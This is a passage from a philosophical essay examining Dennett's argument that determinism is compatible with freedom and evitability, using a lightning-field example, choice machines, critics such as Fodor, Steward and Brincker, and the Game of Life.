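This makes the hidden field different from the chance field, even though the runner starts with the same risk in both. In the hidden field there is something the runner can hope to discover. An expert who knows that a series of numbers comes from a Mersenne twister can work out the generator's state from 624 successive outputs and then predict the rest. Dennett conceded in another setting that such discoveries matter. Information Philosopher's *Dennett's Indeterminism Challenge* (2010), a contribution to a seminar Dennett taught at Tufts, reports that he agreed quantum randomness is better than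 pseudo-randomness for sending secret messages, because a clever eavesdropper might discover the algorithm behind pseudo-random numbers.

The reply also deals with the phased field, which is better for the runner than the hidden field only because she knows more about it. A deterministic twin of the phased field could have the same visible phases, with a hidden generator timing the strikes within each phase. The runner could still wait for a quiet phase and reduce her risk to 1.0 per cent, and if she then learned something about the generator, she could reduce it further. For any field with chance in it, we can describe a deterministic twin in which the runner is at least as safe and might become safer. I think this is the best version of Dennett's point, and it involves no equivocation.

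It's also much weaker than the enhancement claim, since the runner in the twin field is no safer until she learns something about the generator. The comparison assumes that everything else stays the same, including how much she can see. If determinism turned out to be true, that wouldn't give us better information about lightning or anything else. It would mean only that chance didn't rule out perfect knowledge.

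The doubling map lets us estimate how much this would help an agent like us. Suppose our instruments measure the starting number to within one part in a thousand, so our forecasts run out after ten steps. Suppose also that determinism is false, and that a single chance event nudges the starting number by up to one part in a trillion. An error of that size takes about forty steps to fill the range, so even a perfect forecaster who knew everything about the world before the nudge could predict no further than that. Removing the nudge would remove this limit for the perfect forecaster, but our forecasts would still run out after ten steps. Our instruments would have to become about a billion times more accurate before the nudge was what limited us.

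Determinism would matter more if the chance events were large or our instruments superb. If we already knew everything we could about the phased field, the remaining 1.0 per cent would be due to chance alone, and we could hope to reduce it only if the world were deterministic. So the value of determinism to an agent depends on how near she already is to the limit chance places on prediction. People trying to learn about lightning, illness or one another are usually nowhere near it. Even a mind far greater than ours would have difficulty, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal determinism reports that no intelligence within a world remotely like ours could have the computing power to predict that world's actual future.

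Dennett seems to accept much of this when he says that we could do nothing about the effects of our genes if they were "chaotic, let alone random", since chaos in the mathematical sense is deterministic. He is also right to treat randomness as the worse case, because a chaotic disease could be forecast up to some short horizon, while a completely random one could not be forecast at all. But if a patient needed ten years' warning and could get only ten days', it would help her little that her illness was determined.

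Protection doesn't always require a forecast. Power companies run earthed wires above their lines to catch lightning before it reaches the cables. Suppose somebody put up similar wires over the runner's path, and they carried 95 out of every 100 strikes harmlessly to the ground. In the chance field, dangerous strikes would then come at 0.005 per minute, and her risk would fall from 9.5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, as it would in the hidden field. She would be safer under the wires than in a quiet phase of the phased field, and she could set off whenever she liked, without knowing when the next strike was due. The wires do depend on a regularity, since they work only if lightning tends to follow a good conductor to the ground, but the engineer needs to know only that it nearly always does.

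## What reliable judgement requires

A second charge of equivocation can be made even if the runner has the timetable of strikes and plenty of time to read it. It concerns Premise 1 of Dennett's argument, that her freedom requires the capacity to judge reliably what will happen next and to act on that judgement. When Dennett says that she can "get information in advance" and then time her run, we naturally picture her at the edge of the field with several moments at which she might set off. But if determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature fix when she will read the timetable, what she will conclude from it and when she will set off, just as they fix the lightning. The example may therefore appeal to us because we picture her facing several open futures, although a deterministic world has only one.

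The objection in this form is a reconstruction, since the critics who come closest to it write about Dennett's wider theory and don't mention the lightning field. The closest is Miessler, who argues in the blog post *The Problem With Daniel Dennett’s Free Will* that people don't control the inputs that gave them their capabilities, including their ability to predict the future. In an earlier post, *Daniel Dennett on Free Will* (2009), he argued that people who see a flood coming and take precautions have only the illusion of free will, since they are still responding to physical causes in a very complex way.

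### A thin reading and a thick one

The objection works best as a dilemma about what "reliable judgement" means. On a thin reading, a judgement is reliable if it tracks the facts, as a thermometer tracks the temperature or an automatic door tracks the people walking up to it. Being right most of the time isn't enough. In the chance field, 9.5 per cent of minutes contain a strike, so someone who says "no strike" every minute is right 90.5 per cent of the time, but she would say the same in the worst storm of the year. A better measure is the rate of correct warnings minus the rate of false alarms:

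S = P(she says "strike", given a strike) − P(she says "strike", given no strike)

The person who never warns of a strike scores 0 − 0 = 0, and someone who tosses a coin scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. An instrument that warns of 80 per cent of strikes and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet minutes scores 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. Someone who can read an accurate timetable scores 1.

Judgements can score well on this measure even if they are determined. A thermometer in a deterministic world shows 20 degrees because the room is at 20 degrees, and it would show 15 if the room were at 15. So on the thin reading, premise 1 is compatible with determinism, but a critic will deny that tracking amounts to freedom. An automatic door is very reliable, but nobody thinks it has free will. Premise 1 states only a requirement for freedom, and having enough oxygen is also a requirement. But Dennett thinks that better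 judgement makes us freer, so he needs a closer connection between judgement and freedom than the one between oxygen and freedom.

On a thick reading, judging settles a question that is really open. Until the runner decides, the past and the laws of nature allow her either to go or to wait. The philosophers McCall and Lowe describe a judgement of this kind. Jane is choosing between two holidays, and she gives a weight to every feature of each that she can think of, with reasons for the weights. Her decision is the opposite of a coin toss, yet both holidays remain physically possible until she phones her travel agent. If God replayed her deliberation, she might weigh the features slightly differently and choose the other holiday. Jane, as described, seems free, but she couldn't exist in a deterministic world, where every replay from the same starting point would end in the same phone call.

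So the critic argues that determinism allows only a kind of judgement that isn't freedom, and rules out the kind that would be.

However, this dilemma treats two judgements as one. The runner has to forecast when the lightning will strike and then decide when to go. Openness doesn't help her forecast. If an accurate timetable gives the next strike as 12:10, she should conclude that it will come at 12:10, and she would be no better off if the past and the laws of nature also allowed her to conclude 12:20. We want the facts to settle our forecasts. Dennett's phrase "reliable judgments about what's going to happen next" is clearly about forecasts, so he can keep to the thin reading of "reliable judgement" without equivocating.

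Openness is relevant, if at all, to the decision about when to run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when we deliberate, we assume we can perform more than one action. Fischer (2003), in a review of *Freedom Evolves*, pictures this assumption as paths branching off from a fixed past. He says a benefit that lies along some path gives him a reason to take it only if he can "get there from here". So at 12:02, the safety of setting off at 12:03 gives the runner a reason to do so only if some path leads from her present situation to that start. In a deterministic world, only one path leads on from her present situation, and she is deliberating because she doesn't yet know which it is.

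### From a thermostat to the runner

A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools. Below 19 degrees the strip closes a circuit and turns the heating on, and above 21 degrees it opens the circuit. The thermostat tracks the temperature well, but it responds only to how warm the room already is. Even on the thin reading, Dennett's premise requires a judgement about what will happen next, which the thermostat doesn't make.

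A guided missile comes closer. To hit an aircraft that is crossing in front of it at a third of its own speed, a missile has to fly about 19 degrees ahead of the aircraft, since the sine of that angle is one third. Many missiles do this by following a single rule:

a = N × V × ω

Here ω is how fast the direction from the missile to the target is turning, V is how fast the distance between them is shrinking, a is the missile's sideways acceleration, and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. When the direction stops turning and the distance keeps shrinking, the two are on course to collide. If the aircraft swerves, the missile swerves too. It reaches where the aircraft will be, although it contains no list of possible courses and no estimate of where each would lead.

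A chess program does contain something like that. Suppose it has three moves to choose from and its opponent has two possible replies to each. The program scores the six resulting positions, with higher scores being better for itself:

| Move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the pawn | +5 | −9 | −9 |
| Move the knight | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Castle | 0 | −1 | −1 |

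The program assumes that the opponent will find the stronger reply, so it uses the last column to compare the moves and moves the knight. A deterministic program will do this every time it has the same position and settings. But its choice still depends on examining the moves it rejects. If the search had stopped before reaching the second reply to taking the pawn, the program would have taken the pawn and probably lost its queen.

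The runner also compares several acts. She can remember the last storm, ask someone who knows the field, and consider whether crossing is worth any risk.

The four cases differ a good deal in how much they can take into account on the thin reading, but if determinism is true they are all alike on the thick reading, since none of them settles an open question. Someone who accepts only the thick reading still has to describe how a thermostat differs from a person, and will need something like Dennett's account to do it.

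Openness wouldn't be enough for freedom either. An engineer could wire a thermostat to a radioactive source so that each decay had some chance of flipping the switch. On the standard view of quantum mechanics, whether the heating came on would then be genuinely open, but the thermostat would be no closer to judging anything. If Jane is free, it is at least partly because of her weights and her reasons.

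### Choice machines

Dennett distinguished between these cases using an idea he credited to Gary Drescher, a researcher in artificial intelligence. In the Reason interview he described a situation-action machine as one that follows rules of the form "If in situation X, do A". A person would be like this if he made important decisions by following a list in his wallet without knowing why it said what it did. A choice machine works out the likely outcomes of different acts and picks an act according to how much it values the outcome. Dennett said that both are machines but one is "much more free than the other". By this test the thermostat and the missile are situation-action machines, while the chess program and the runner are choice machines.

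Drescher (2009), in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, used a computer simulation to argue that choice needs no exception to determinism. The program specifies how its virtual world starts and how to calculate everything that happens next. In that world, an agent stands between some fruit and a cliff. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left. It prefers the fruit, so it moves right. It never moves left, because it has worked out what would happen if it did. Drescher thinks this is more or less what we do when we choose.

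He rejects the objection that the agent didn't really choose, because the outcome was already settled. One might as well say, he replies, that a computer doesn't really add up a list of numbers because the total was already settled. Clark, in a review of Drescher's *Good and Real*, quotes a similar comparison with a motor, which really does exert force even if it was bound to do so.

*Determinism and Luck* uses much the same comparison to make determinism look threatening. It sets out an argument that if purely physical causes outside my control produce my deliberation, then I can't contribute to it, and it must be as mechanical as an adding machine. The first half of that conclusion doesn't follow. An adding machine contributes a great deal to the total it prints, since a machine that worked differently would print a different one. If my deliberation consists of events in my brain, those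 events aren't something that happens to me while I look on. Brincker quotes Dennett on this point: "You are not out of the loop; you *are* the loop." Dennett and Drescher accept the other half of the conclusion, that deliberation is mechanical.

Their answer shows that a determined agent can compare several acts, and that the comparison can lead to what it does. This goes beyond the thin reading, since a thermometer compares nothing, but it falls short of the thick reading because the agent by the cliff was always going to move right.

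The distinction is also a problem for premise 1. People have used computers to work out the correct result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, so a program could store a best move for each. It would never make a mistake in those positions, but it would be a situation-action machine, and by Dennett's standard less free than a beginner who works out her own moves and gets half of them wrong. Greater reliability therefore increases freedom only if other things are equal, including how the judgement leads to the act, which is what Dennett's account of freedom mainly depends on.

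### Whether an option has to be more than represented

A choice machine has to represent several acts to compare them, but that doesn't mean it has several options. The runner can imagine flying over the field and work out that this would be quicker, even though flying isn't one of her options.

An obvious remedy is to add the condition that the act would happen if she chose it. Setting off at 12:03 meets this condition, because her legs would carry her if she decided to go then, but flying does not. Brincker quotes a definition from *Elbow Room* that includes a similar condition. Dennett says that an agent has a real opportunity when it is informed about a situation in which the outcome of its deliberation will be decisive. More than one alternative is then possible "so far as the agent or self-controller is concerned". The runner doesn't know what she will decide until she decides, and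 her decision determines whether she sets off, both of which can be true in a deterministic world.

A well-known example tests whether this is enough. A woman is in a room with two doors and knows that one is locked, but not which. It would be odd for her to deliberate about which door to leave by. A runner who believes in determinism seems to be in the same position, since she knows that the past and the laws allow only one of her options, but not which. But the woman may choose a door and find that it won't open, whereas the runner will never decide to go at 12:03 and find that determinism prevents it, because whichever option she decides on is the one that was possible all along. The example is therefore a poor argument that determinists can't sensibly deliberate. A critic could still reply that having only one door open is a restriction, even if one is certain to pick that door.

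Drescher accepts a stranger consequence of his view, which is that he has a choice about some facts about the distant past. Suppose the universe is deterministic, and consider the states that, under the laws of physics, lead to his right hand being up a billion years later. If he raises his hand now, the universe must have been in one of those states a billion years ago, and if he keeps it down, it must have been in some other state. He can't change or cause the past, but he says he has "exactly as much choice" about whether the universe was in one of those states as about whether to raise his hand. Most of us are sure that we have no choice about what the universe was like a billion years ago, so a critic can use the same comparison to conclude that Drescher has no choice about his hand. Fischer finds the idea that each path open to him has its own past "as unintuitive as it is unlovely".

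Drescher concedes that a fully convincing case would require a theory he doesn't have, one that explains what it means to say that something would be true if one acted in a certain way. The dispute is close to the one about the consequence argument, and what makes a represented act an option depends on what "can" means in that argument. For an agent trying to cross a field, though, it's enough that her comparison is accurate and that her legs do what she decides. Any further openness would have to matter for some other reason, such as its bearing on whether she deserves praise or blame.

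### Laws of nature and laws of thought

The example has so far assumed that the runner reads her timetable correctly, which determinism doesn't guarantee. In an online forum, a self-described naturalistic libertarian criticised the argument that freedom requires rationality, that rationality means following rules, and that determinism ensures we follow them. He objected that determinism guarantees that we obey the laws of nature, but not the laws of thought. If determinism is true, lapses of reason are as determined as everything else. He added that we are, if anything, quicker to look for an outside cause, such as drink or drugs, when people behave irrationally than when they behave rationally.

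A calculator with a faulty chip might show 13 as the sum of 5 and 7. Its currents obey the laws of physics as strictly as those in a working calculator, and given the fault, it had to show 13. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical navigation units, one as a backup for the other. Both ran the same software, and they failed within a tenth of a second of each other because a number was too big for the space allowed for it. The rocket broke up soon afterwards. The second unit was useless as a backup because it did the same thing as the first in the same circumstances.

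Suppose the strikes come exactly ten minutes apart and the runner takes a minute to cross. If she misreads the timetable on one visit in twenty and then sets off at an effectively arbitrary moment, her risk on those visits is one in ten. Her overall risk is 0.05 × 0.1, or half a per cent. This figure is the same whether her misreadings are determined, perhaps by how badly she slept, or happen by chance. A runner who always mistakes the strike times for safe starting times is much worse off, although her behaviour is regular.

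Reliable judgement doesn't require the removal of chance from the brain, although Dennett could rightly reply that chance would be one more source of error and that determinism removes it. Suppose three computers answer a yes-or-no question, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting it wrong. If we go by the majority, we get a wrong answer only when at least two of them are wrong, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000. With more computers it becomes smaller still. Engineers can therefore build a very reliable machine out of parts that sometimes fail by chance. Going by the majority doesn't help when all three computers have the same fault in their software, because they will all give the same wrong answer.

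Dennett's explanation of why some people are better judges than others doesn't appeal to determinism either. He told Reason magazine that responsible adults have the same kind of physics in their brains as everybody else, but their brains are organised differently, so they can respond to information and reasons and reflect on what they are doing. This explanation fits the calculators well. The working one differs from the faulty one in how it was put together, and both could exist in a world with or without chance.

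### Agents in a thin sense

Jerry Fodor, in the London Review of Books, complained that Dennett's agents are agents only in a thin sense. According to Fodor, Dennett counts a creature as an agent if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as one, even if it doesn't act on its preferences or has none. Fodor objected that whether he himself is an agent depends on what causes his actions, not on what helps other people to predict them. He thought Dennett's view gives no clear point at which we may drop the inverted commas as we go from a rock that "wants" to roll away when kicked, through a cat that "wants" its dinner, to an author who really does want to finish a review.

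If Fodor is right about Dennett, the runner only behaves as though she were judging when to run. But Fodor's description doesn't fit Dennett's distinction between the two kinds of machine. If two chess programs always made the same moves, one by searching and the other by looking them up in an impossibly long list, we could predict both equally well by asking what a good player would do. If agency were only this kind of predictability, Dennett would have to call them equally free. In the interview, though, he calls a choice machine freer because of how it arrives at its acts, which is a fact about the machine and not about whoever is watching. So either Dennett was less committed to the thin view than Fodor thought, or he wasn't entitled to the distinction.

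Fodor also accused Dennett of equivocating, but over perspectives rather than judgement. He said Dennett shows that we are free according to one perspective and determined according to another, then writes as though he had shown that freedom itself is compatible with determinism. An oar half in the water looks bent but feels straight, and nobody concludes from this that a bent oar can be straight. This is a good objection to any argument that relies only on how things look to an agent. It has less force against Drescher's simulation, because the comparison between fruit and cliff really takes place in the program, whatever perspective one describes it from.

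Fodor's own position weakens the dilemma. Although he was one of Dennett's fiercest critics, he thought that people act out of their beliefs and desires whether or not determinism is true, and denied only that they would be free if it were. So he accepted that a person in a deterministic world can really judge when the lightning will strike and run because of that judgement.

In his Logos review, *Daniel Dennett’s Choice*, Roger Gilman makes the charge of redefinition more specific. He quotes Dennett as describing freedom as the capacity "to achieve what is of value in a range of circumstances", and answers that thermostats can do that but don't "own" the values they seek. This is a fair objection to the definition as quoted. Somebody else sets a thermostat to 20 degrees or picks a missile's target, and neither device can consider whether it should be doing something else.

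Dennett would reply that people can ask this. He told Reason that human choice machines choose their values on the basis of what they know. People don't choose their parents, culture or kindergarten teacher, but as they grow up they can gradually take responsibility for what they do, and eventually their parents have to let go. He described our responsibility for our values as "not absolute" but also "not zero". Gilman wants ultimate responsibility, which doesn't pass back to earlier causes. Growing up doesn't supply that, since whatever leads people to revise their values has causes too. Miessler similarly objects that nobody controls the inputs. But this is the old regress about character, which indeterminism wouldn't stop either.

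Gilman takes another argument from Kant. To regard myself as acting rather than merely behaving, I have to presume that I freely endorse my beliefs and values. If freedom is an illusion, then I don't freely endorse the claim that it is one. Perhaps we can't reason without presuming something of this sort, but it might be enough to presume that good reasons affect what we conclude, as they can in a deterministic world. Even if we have to presume more than that, the presumption may be false.

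The biologist Jerry Coyne reached a verdict like Gilman's from the opposite direction, as a determinist who thinks determinism rules out the free will many people believe in. In *Sam Harris vs. Dan Dennett on free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2014), he called Dennett's solution largely semantic because it redefines free will as an evolved ability of the brain to produce decisions. But a redefinition isn't an equivocation if the author announces it and keeps to it. Dennett did announce his, though not prominently. Gilman quotes him conceding that tradition gives free will properties his own version lacks, and calls this a confession "in small print".

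### Evolved control in a timeless world

Brincker instead finds a tension between Dennett's account of control and his picture of a deterministic world. She shares his view that our control over what we do evolved gradually, and accepts that free will as he describes it may be compatible with determinism. On his account, control takes time. He calls the exact instant of a decision a myth, and says that free will is smeared out over time. Yet he defines determinism by what is possible at an instant, and illustrates it with toy universes that jump from one complete state to the next.

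A similar mismatch concerns what agents can perceive. One of Dennett's favourite examples is a drinks machine that accepts quarters and any other coin it can't tell from a quarter. Who gets a drink depends on which coins the machine can tell apart, so the limits on what it can detect have real effects. But his toy universes have a bottom level where nothing is hidden, and the rules at that level determine everything that happens. Brincker suspects that there may be no such level, and that what agents notice and what they manage to hide may help shape events in ways that neither determinism nor chance describes.

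She presents this as a possibility, not a finished theory. In the lightning example, the runner's judgement would then help to make the future instead of being fixed by the past. The tension she describes isn't a contradiction, however. A printed score contains a whole melody at once, but the melody still takes three minutes to play, and the last note may still resolve a chord from the bar before. Similarly, a complete description of the world could include the runner's whole deliberation without making it any shorter or less important to what she does. Drescher builds this into his simulation, where all events "just sit, statically, in spacetime" and the agent still has to work out which way to go.

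The timeless picture doesn't depend on determinism either. Brincker quotes a passage from *Elbow Room* in which Dennett imagines the whole of history laid out before us. He says we would see no branches, because only one thing actually happens at each point, whether or not anything determined it. So an objection that the runner's start time is already in the timeless picture would also count against Jane's holiday. The critic has to mean that the past and the laws of nature determine when the runner starts, since only that depends on determinism.

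### Whether the objection assumes incompatibilism

Dennett could reply that the dilemma begs the question, because only an incompatibilist would accept that a judgement must settle an open question to be free. This reply works if the critic is trying to show that the runner isn't free. But the critic may be making the more modest claim that the example persuades us only because we forget that her decision is determined too. That claim is about why the story appeals to us, so incompatibilists and compatibilists can test it in the same way, by retelling the story with the determinism made explicit.

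Suppose that at noon the past and the laws of nature settle that Ada will read the timetable at 12:02, see that the next strike is due at 12:10, and set off at 12:03. They also settle that Ben, standing beside her, will ignore the timetable and set off half a minute before the strike. Ada gets across and the lightning hits Ben. It's still plainly better to be Ada. She is safe because she understood the timetable, and she would have waited if the strike had been due at 12:03:30. So a good part of the example's appeal doesn't depend on open futures.

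The thought that Ada is free and that Ben has only himself to blame seems to fade. Some readers will feel this strongly and others not at all. Sam Harris, a critic of free will, thinks the freedom that compatibilists defend isn't the one most people feel they have. Skeptic Ink quotes Dennett's answer that this is a guess about what people think, that questionnaires could test it, and that an early attempt suggests Harris is mistaken. Surveys can help assess the charge of redefinition by showing what people mean by "free will", but they can't show whether Ada has that kind of freedom.

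The thick reading can occur to compatibilists too. Fischer agrees with Dennett that determinism is compatible with moral responsibility and with a sort of freedom, but he finds it hard to give up the idea that his freedom is a power to add to the past as it actually was. He criticises Dennett for dismissing that idea as uninteresting. If Fischer is right about how we ordinarily see our choices, most people who hear about the lightning field will imagine a runner with that power, whatever Dennett intended.

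This charge of equivocation is still weaker than the one about "random". The "reliable judgement" in premise 1 can mean accurate forecasting throughout the argument, and people in a deterministic world can forecast accurately and act on their forecasts. Dennett calls the result freedom, and the example supports him if he means the control that Ada has and Ben lacks. But a reader may take him to mean that Ben, too, could have read the timetable, and the example gives no reason to believe that.

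## Avoiding what was going to happen

Dennett argued that a deterministic world can be full of creatures that avoid things. In such a world, the past and the laws of nature fix whether lightning will hit the runner, so it seems odd to say that she avoids it. If the lightning was always going to miss her, there was nothing to avoid, and if it was going to hit her, nothing she did could have helped. Dennett thought this reasoning confuses determinism with inevitability, which he took to mean unavoidability. He told Reason that if his book accomplished one thing, he wanted it to "break the bad habit of putting determinism and inevitability together". He called the capacity to foresee a harm and act so that it doesn't happen "evitability".

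### Fatalism and the baseball

A fatalist thinks that some things will happen whatever anyone does. Cicero records a fatalist argument about illness. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, a doctor can't help. So there is no point in calling one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that you may be fated to recover *by* calling the doctor.

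Dennett similarly answers that even in a deterministic world, your actions help to settle what happens. Those actions depend in turn on your knowledge, which also has causes. Suppose a hidden machine sends down a lightning bolt whenever anyone steps onto the runner's field. Anyone who crosses will be struck no matter when she sets off, which is close to fatalism. In the field with a timetable, she is struck if she sets off just before a flash but not if she sets off just after one. Both fields can be deterministic, so determinism doesn't settle whether her timing matters.

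Bailey asked whether determinism would mean that John F. Kennedy's assassination had been "going to happen" since the Big Bang. Dennett replied that the phrase is misleading. A baseball thrown at your head is "going to" hit you until you see it and duck. In that sense, he said, the assassination was not going to happen, because nothing guaranteed it regardless of what people did. Kennedy might have overslept, for example.

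This doesn't quite answer Bailey, because "going to happen" has two senses. Suppose the ball is fifteen metres away and travelling at 30 metres a second. Calculating from its speed and direction, we expect it to reach the batter's head in half a second, so in one sense it is going to hit him. But this calculation leaves out the batter. In a deterministic world, a full calculation that included the light entering his eyes and the state of his nerves and muscles would show that the ball will miss. Bailey was asking about what the full calculation would show, and in that sense the assassination was going to happen all along if determinism is true.

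Dennett used both senses. In the interview, he says the ball was going to hit you until you ducked. In a passage from *Freedom Evolves* that Steward quotes, he says it was "never really going to" hit you, because it set off your avoidance system. Each statement is true in its own sense, and either way, ducking is worthwhile. This refutes the fatalist, but an incompatibilist can agree that ducking works and still worry that the past fixed who would duck.

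### The Game of Life

To separate determinism from inevitability, Dennett looked for a deterministic world simple enough for us to see everything in it. He chose the Game of Life, devised by the British mathematician John Conway. Its world is a grid of square cells, each either on or off, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. A single rule gives the state of every cell at the next step:

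- If exactly two of its neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, the cell will be on.
- Otherwise, the cell will be off.

If three cells in a horizontal row are on and all the others are off, the middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. The two end cells have only one each, so they go off. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three each, so they come on. The row is now a column, and at the next step it becomes a row again.

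This world is deterministic because the rule gives exactly one result for each cell, so every grid has exactly one successor. Once someone chooses the starting grid, neither chance nor a player affects what follows. The present grid determines all later grids but not the earlier ones. As Dennett notes, a square of four cells may have come from an identical square or from any of four L-shapes.

The most famous pattern is the glider, which has five cells:

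```
Start     Step 1    Step 2    Step 3    Step 4
.#..      ....      ....      ....      ....
..#.      #.#.      ..#.      .#..      ..#.
###.      .##.      #.#.      ..##      ...#
....      .#..      .##.      .##.      .###
```

After four steps the original shape is back, one cell further down and one to the right. Cells only turn on and off and never move, but it is natural to say that the glider has moved. Another pattern, the eater, can destroy a glider that runs into it. A bridge of cells forms between the two and then dies of overcrowding, removing part of each pattern, and only the eater grows back.

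Enthusiasts who design such patterns think about gliders and eaters and hardly ever about single cells. They have little choice, because a grid of a million by a million cells has 2^(10^12) possible starting states, a number about 300 billion digits long, which is too many to find an interesting one by trial and error. Designers also have to protect their patterns. Steward repeats Dennett's example of a designer who needed to keep a stray glider away from the remains of a reaction. He had no room for an ordinary eater, so he used two other small patterns, a "tub with tail" and a block.

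A large enough pattern could also move out of a glider's way. A cell's next state depends only on itself and its neighbours, so no influence can spread faster than one cell per step, while a glider needs four steps to move one cell diagonally. Suppose a pattern has an outpost 100 cells away, in the direction of an approaching glider. The glider will take 400 steps to get from the outpost to the pattern. A signal at half the maximum speed would take 200, leaving the pattern 200 steps to move. Conway showed that Life patterns can do any computation a computer can, so the pattern could even compute which way to move.

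### From avoiders to evitability

Dennett uses such patterns to support his first premise, that some deterministic worlds contain avoiders avoiding harms. His second premise is that whatever is avoided is avoidable, and he infers that not everything in those worlds is inevitable. One such world would be enough to show that determinism doesn't imply inevitability. Dennett doesn't have to claim that our world is deterministic, or that anything in the Game of Life is free.

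In the book, an imaginary objector called Conrad attacks the first premise. He says real avoidance changes something that was going to happen into something that doesn't happen, and that this never occurs in the Game of Life. Dennett replies with the baseball example. He could have added that if "going to happen" means what will actually happen, nobody in any world meets Conrad's standard. Even where the future is open, only one thing happens, and a person who ducks hasn't turned an actual blow into a miss. *MAR 10*, a set of Gonzaga University course notes on the book, reports that Dennett made a similar point, that we can change only anticipated outcomes. He also observed that a batter may choose not to avoid the ball, letting it hit him so that he can get on base.

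Conrad could instead make a better objection, that in an indeterministic world the blow was really possible until the batter ducked, while in a deterministic world it never was. Steward's criticism starts from this question of what was possible.

### Steward's criticism

Steward grants the first premise for the sake of argument and asks what the conclusion means. She calls the things that avoiders avoid "fates" and describes each with a "that" clause, such as "that glider G is eaten by eater E".

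On the most natural reading of the argument, the avoided fates are what isn't inevitable. Steward objects that these fates never happened. When an incompatibilist says that everything in a deterministic world is inevitable, she means everything that happens there. A genuine coin from your pocket doesn't refute the claim that every coin in a jar is a forgery. Similarly, an incompatibilist can agree that a blow that never landed wasn't inevitable. On this reading the conclusion is true, but nobody would deny it.

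Steward therefore tries to build a stronger argument that uses the avoided fates as evidence about what did happen. It adds the premises that whatever is avoidable could have come about, and that if an avoided fate could have come about, not everything that actually happened was inevitable. For example, if the ball could have hit the batter, the miss wasn't inevitable. An incompatibilist would certainly deny this conclusion, so it is worth establishing.

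But it also seems to contradict Dennett's own definition of determinism, which he took from van Inwagen. On that definition there is "at any instant exactly one physically possible future". If the only possible future was a miss, it is hard to see how the ball could have hit.

Dennett responds that what counts as possible depends on which worlds we consider. In the narrow sense, we consider only worlds that have the same laws as ours and match it exactly at some moment. Under determinism, the ball misses the batter in all of them. In the broad sense, we also consider worlds that differ slightly from ours, including one in which the batter glances away for a moment and the ball hits him. We can therefore say without contradiction that a hit was possible in the broad sense but not in the narrow one.

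But Steward points out that "inevitable" must then have two senses too, since it roughly means that nothing else could have happened.

| Cases considered | Could the ball have hit him? | Was the miss inevitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly different from the actual one (broad) | Yes | No |
| Exactly like the actual one (narrow) | No | Yes |

So Dennett can conclude only that determinism doesn't imply inevitability in the broad sense, though it plainly does in the narrow sense. Dennett has Conrad insist that everything in a deterministic world must be inevitable in some sense, and challenges him to name that sense. Steward thinks this is "the easiest thing in the world" to do, given the definition of determinism.

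Dennett tried to exclude the narrow sense by appealing to the origin of "inevitable". If the word means unavoidable, he asked, unavoidable by whom? He argued that the universe isn't an agent with an interest in avoiding anything, and that some agents in deterministic worlds are very good at avoiding harm. Steward answers that a word's meaning can change from its original one. "Impossible" comes from a verb meaning "to be able", but we use it for states of affairs unrelated to anyone's abilities. We can likewise call the collapse of a crumbling cliff inevitable, even if nobody was there to prevent it. She is surely right, and an argument about determinism can't rest on etymology.

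Perhaps only the broad sense matters. Steward replies that people who worry about determinism want to know what they could have done in the situation they were actually in. Telling them what would have been possible in a slightly different situation may not help, and Dennett doesn't explain why it should. In *Natural Freedom*, a reply to three other critics, he concedes that we can define kinds of free will that are incompatible with determinism, and asks whether they matter. He could say the same about the narrow kind of inevitability. That would be reasonable, but it would replace the unqualified claim that determinism doesn't imply inevitability with a claim about which kind of inevitability we should care about.

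Steward's final criticism is more fundamental, because she rejects the idea that "could have" depends on a choice of cases. When a driver who took a wrong turning says that she could have turned left, she decides whether this is true by thinking back to the actual junction, not by surveying other worlds. She recalls that no sign forbade the turn and nobody was holding a gun to her head. Without the broad and narrow senses of "could have", Steward says, it is self-contradictory to claim that avoided fates could have come about in a deterministic world. Dennett must then deny either that patterns in the Game of Life really avoid anything or that calling a fate avoidable implies that it could have come about. Steward considers the choice largely a matter of terminology.

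This last charge depends on the word "possible" in Dennett's definition, and Steward notes that some of her points may not hold for other definitions. If determinism means only that the past and the laws entail the future, the contradiction isn't obvious. An eater that no glider ever reaches still has the power to destroy gliders, although the starting grid and the rule entail that it never will. An incompatibilist would answer that having a power isn't enough, and that whatever has it must be able to use it then and there. Steward thinks our everyday beliefs about what could have happened are true. She also thinks determinism as Dennett defines it conflicts with them, so we'd need a very good reason to think it might be true.

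### What exactly is avoided

If the batter was always going to duck, we might wonder what he avoids. Steward's "that" clauses are more helpful here than talk of events. The batter avoids its being the case that this pitch hits him, whether on the ear or the nose. He can't have avoided a particular event, because there was no such event, only a blow that never landed and so has no exact force. Nor does he avoid a kind of event, such as being hit by a baseball, since the next pitch may hit him.

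Avoiding something can't just mean preventing what an observer expected, though Dennett's remark about anticipated outcomes suggests this reading. A spectator may misjudge a wide throw and expect it to hit the batter, but when it sails past, nobody has avoided anything. And when a blink keeps grit out of someone's eye, the grit was a real danger even if nobody expected it.

A better account combines three conditions. A creature avoids a harm if the harm doesn't happen, the harm would have happened if not for what the creature did, and the creature did it because of some sign that the harm was coming. A man who bends down to tie his shoelace just as a ball flies over his head meets the first two conditions but not the third, so we wouldn't say that he dodged the ball, only that he was lucky.

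Deterministic creatures can meet all three conditions. In the Game of Life, we can check the second by deleting the outpost from the starting grid and running the program again. If the glider now hits the pattern, the warning made the difference. The rerun has only one possible result, so there is a definite answer about what would have happened. But because this check changes the starting grid, it concerns possibility in the broad sense and doesn't show that the pattern could have been hit with its outpost in place and working. Avoidance in this sense is therefore real and compatible with the narrow inevitability that worries incompatibilists.

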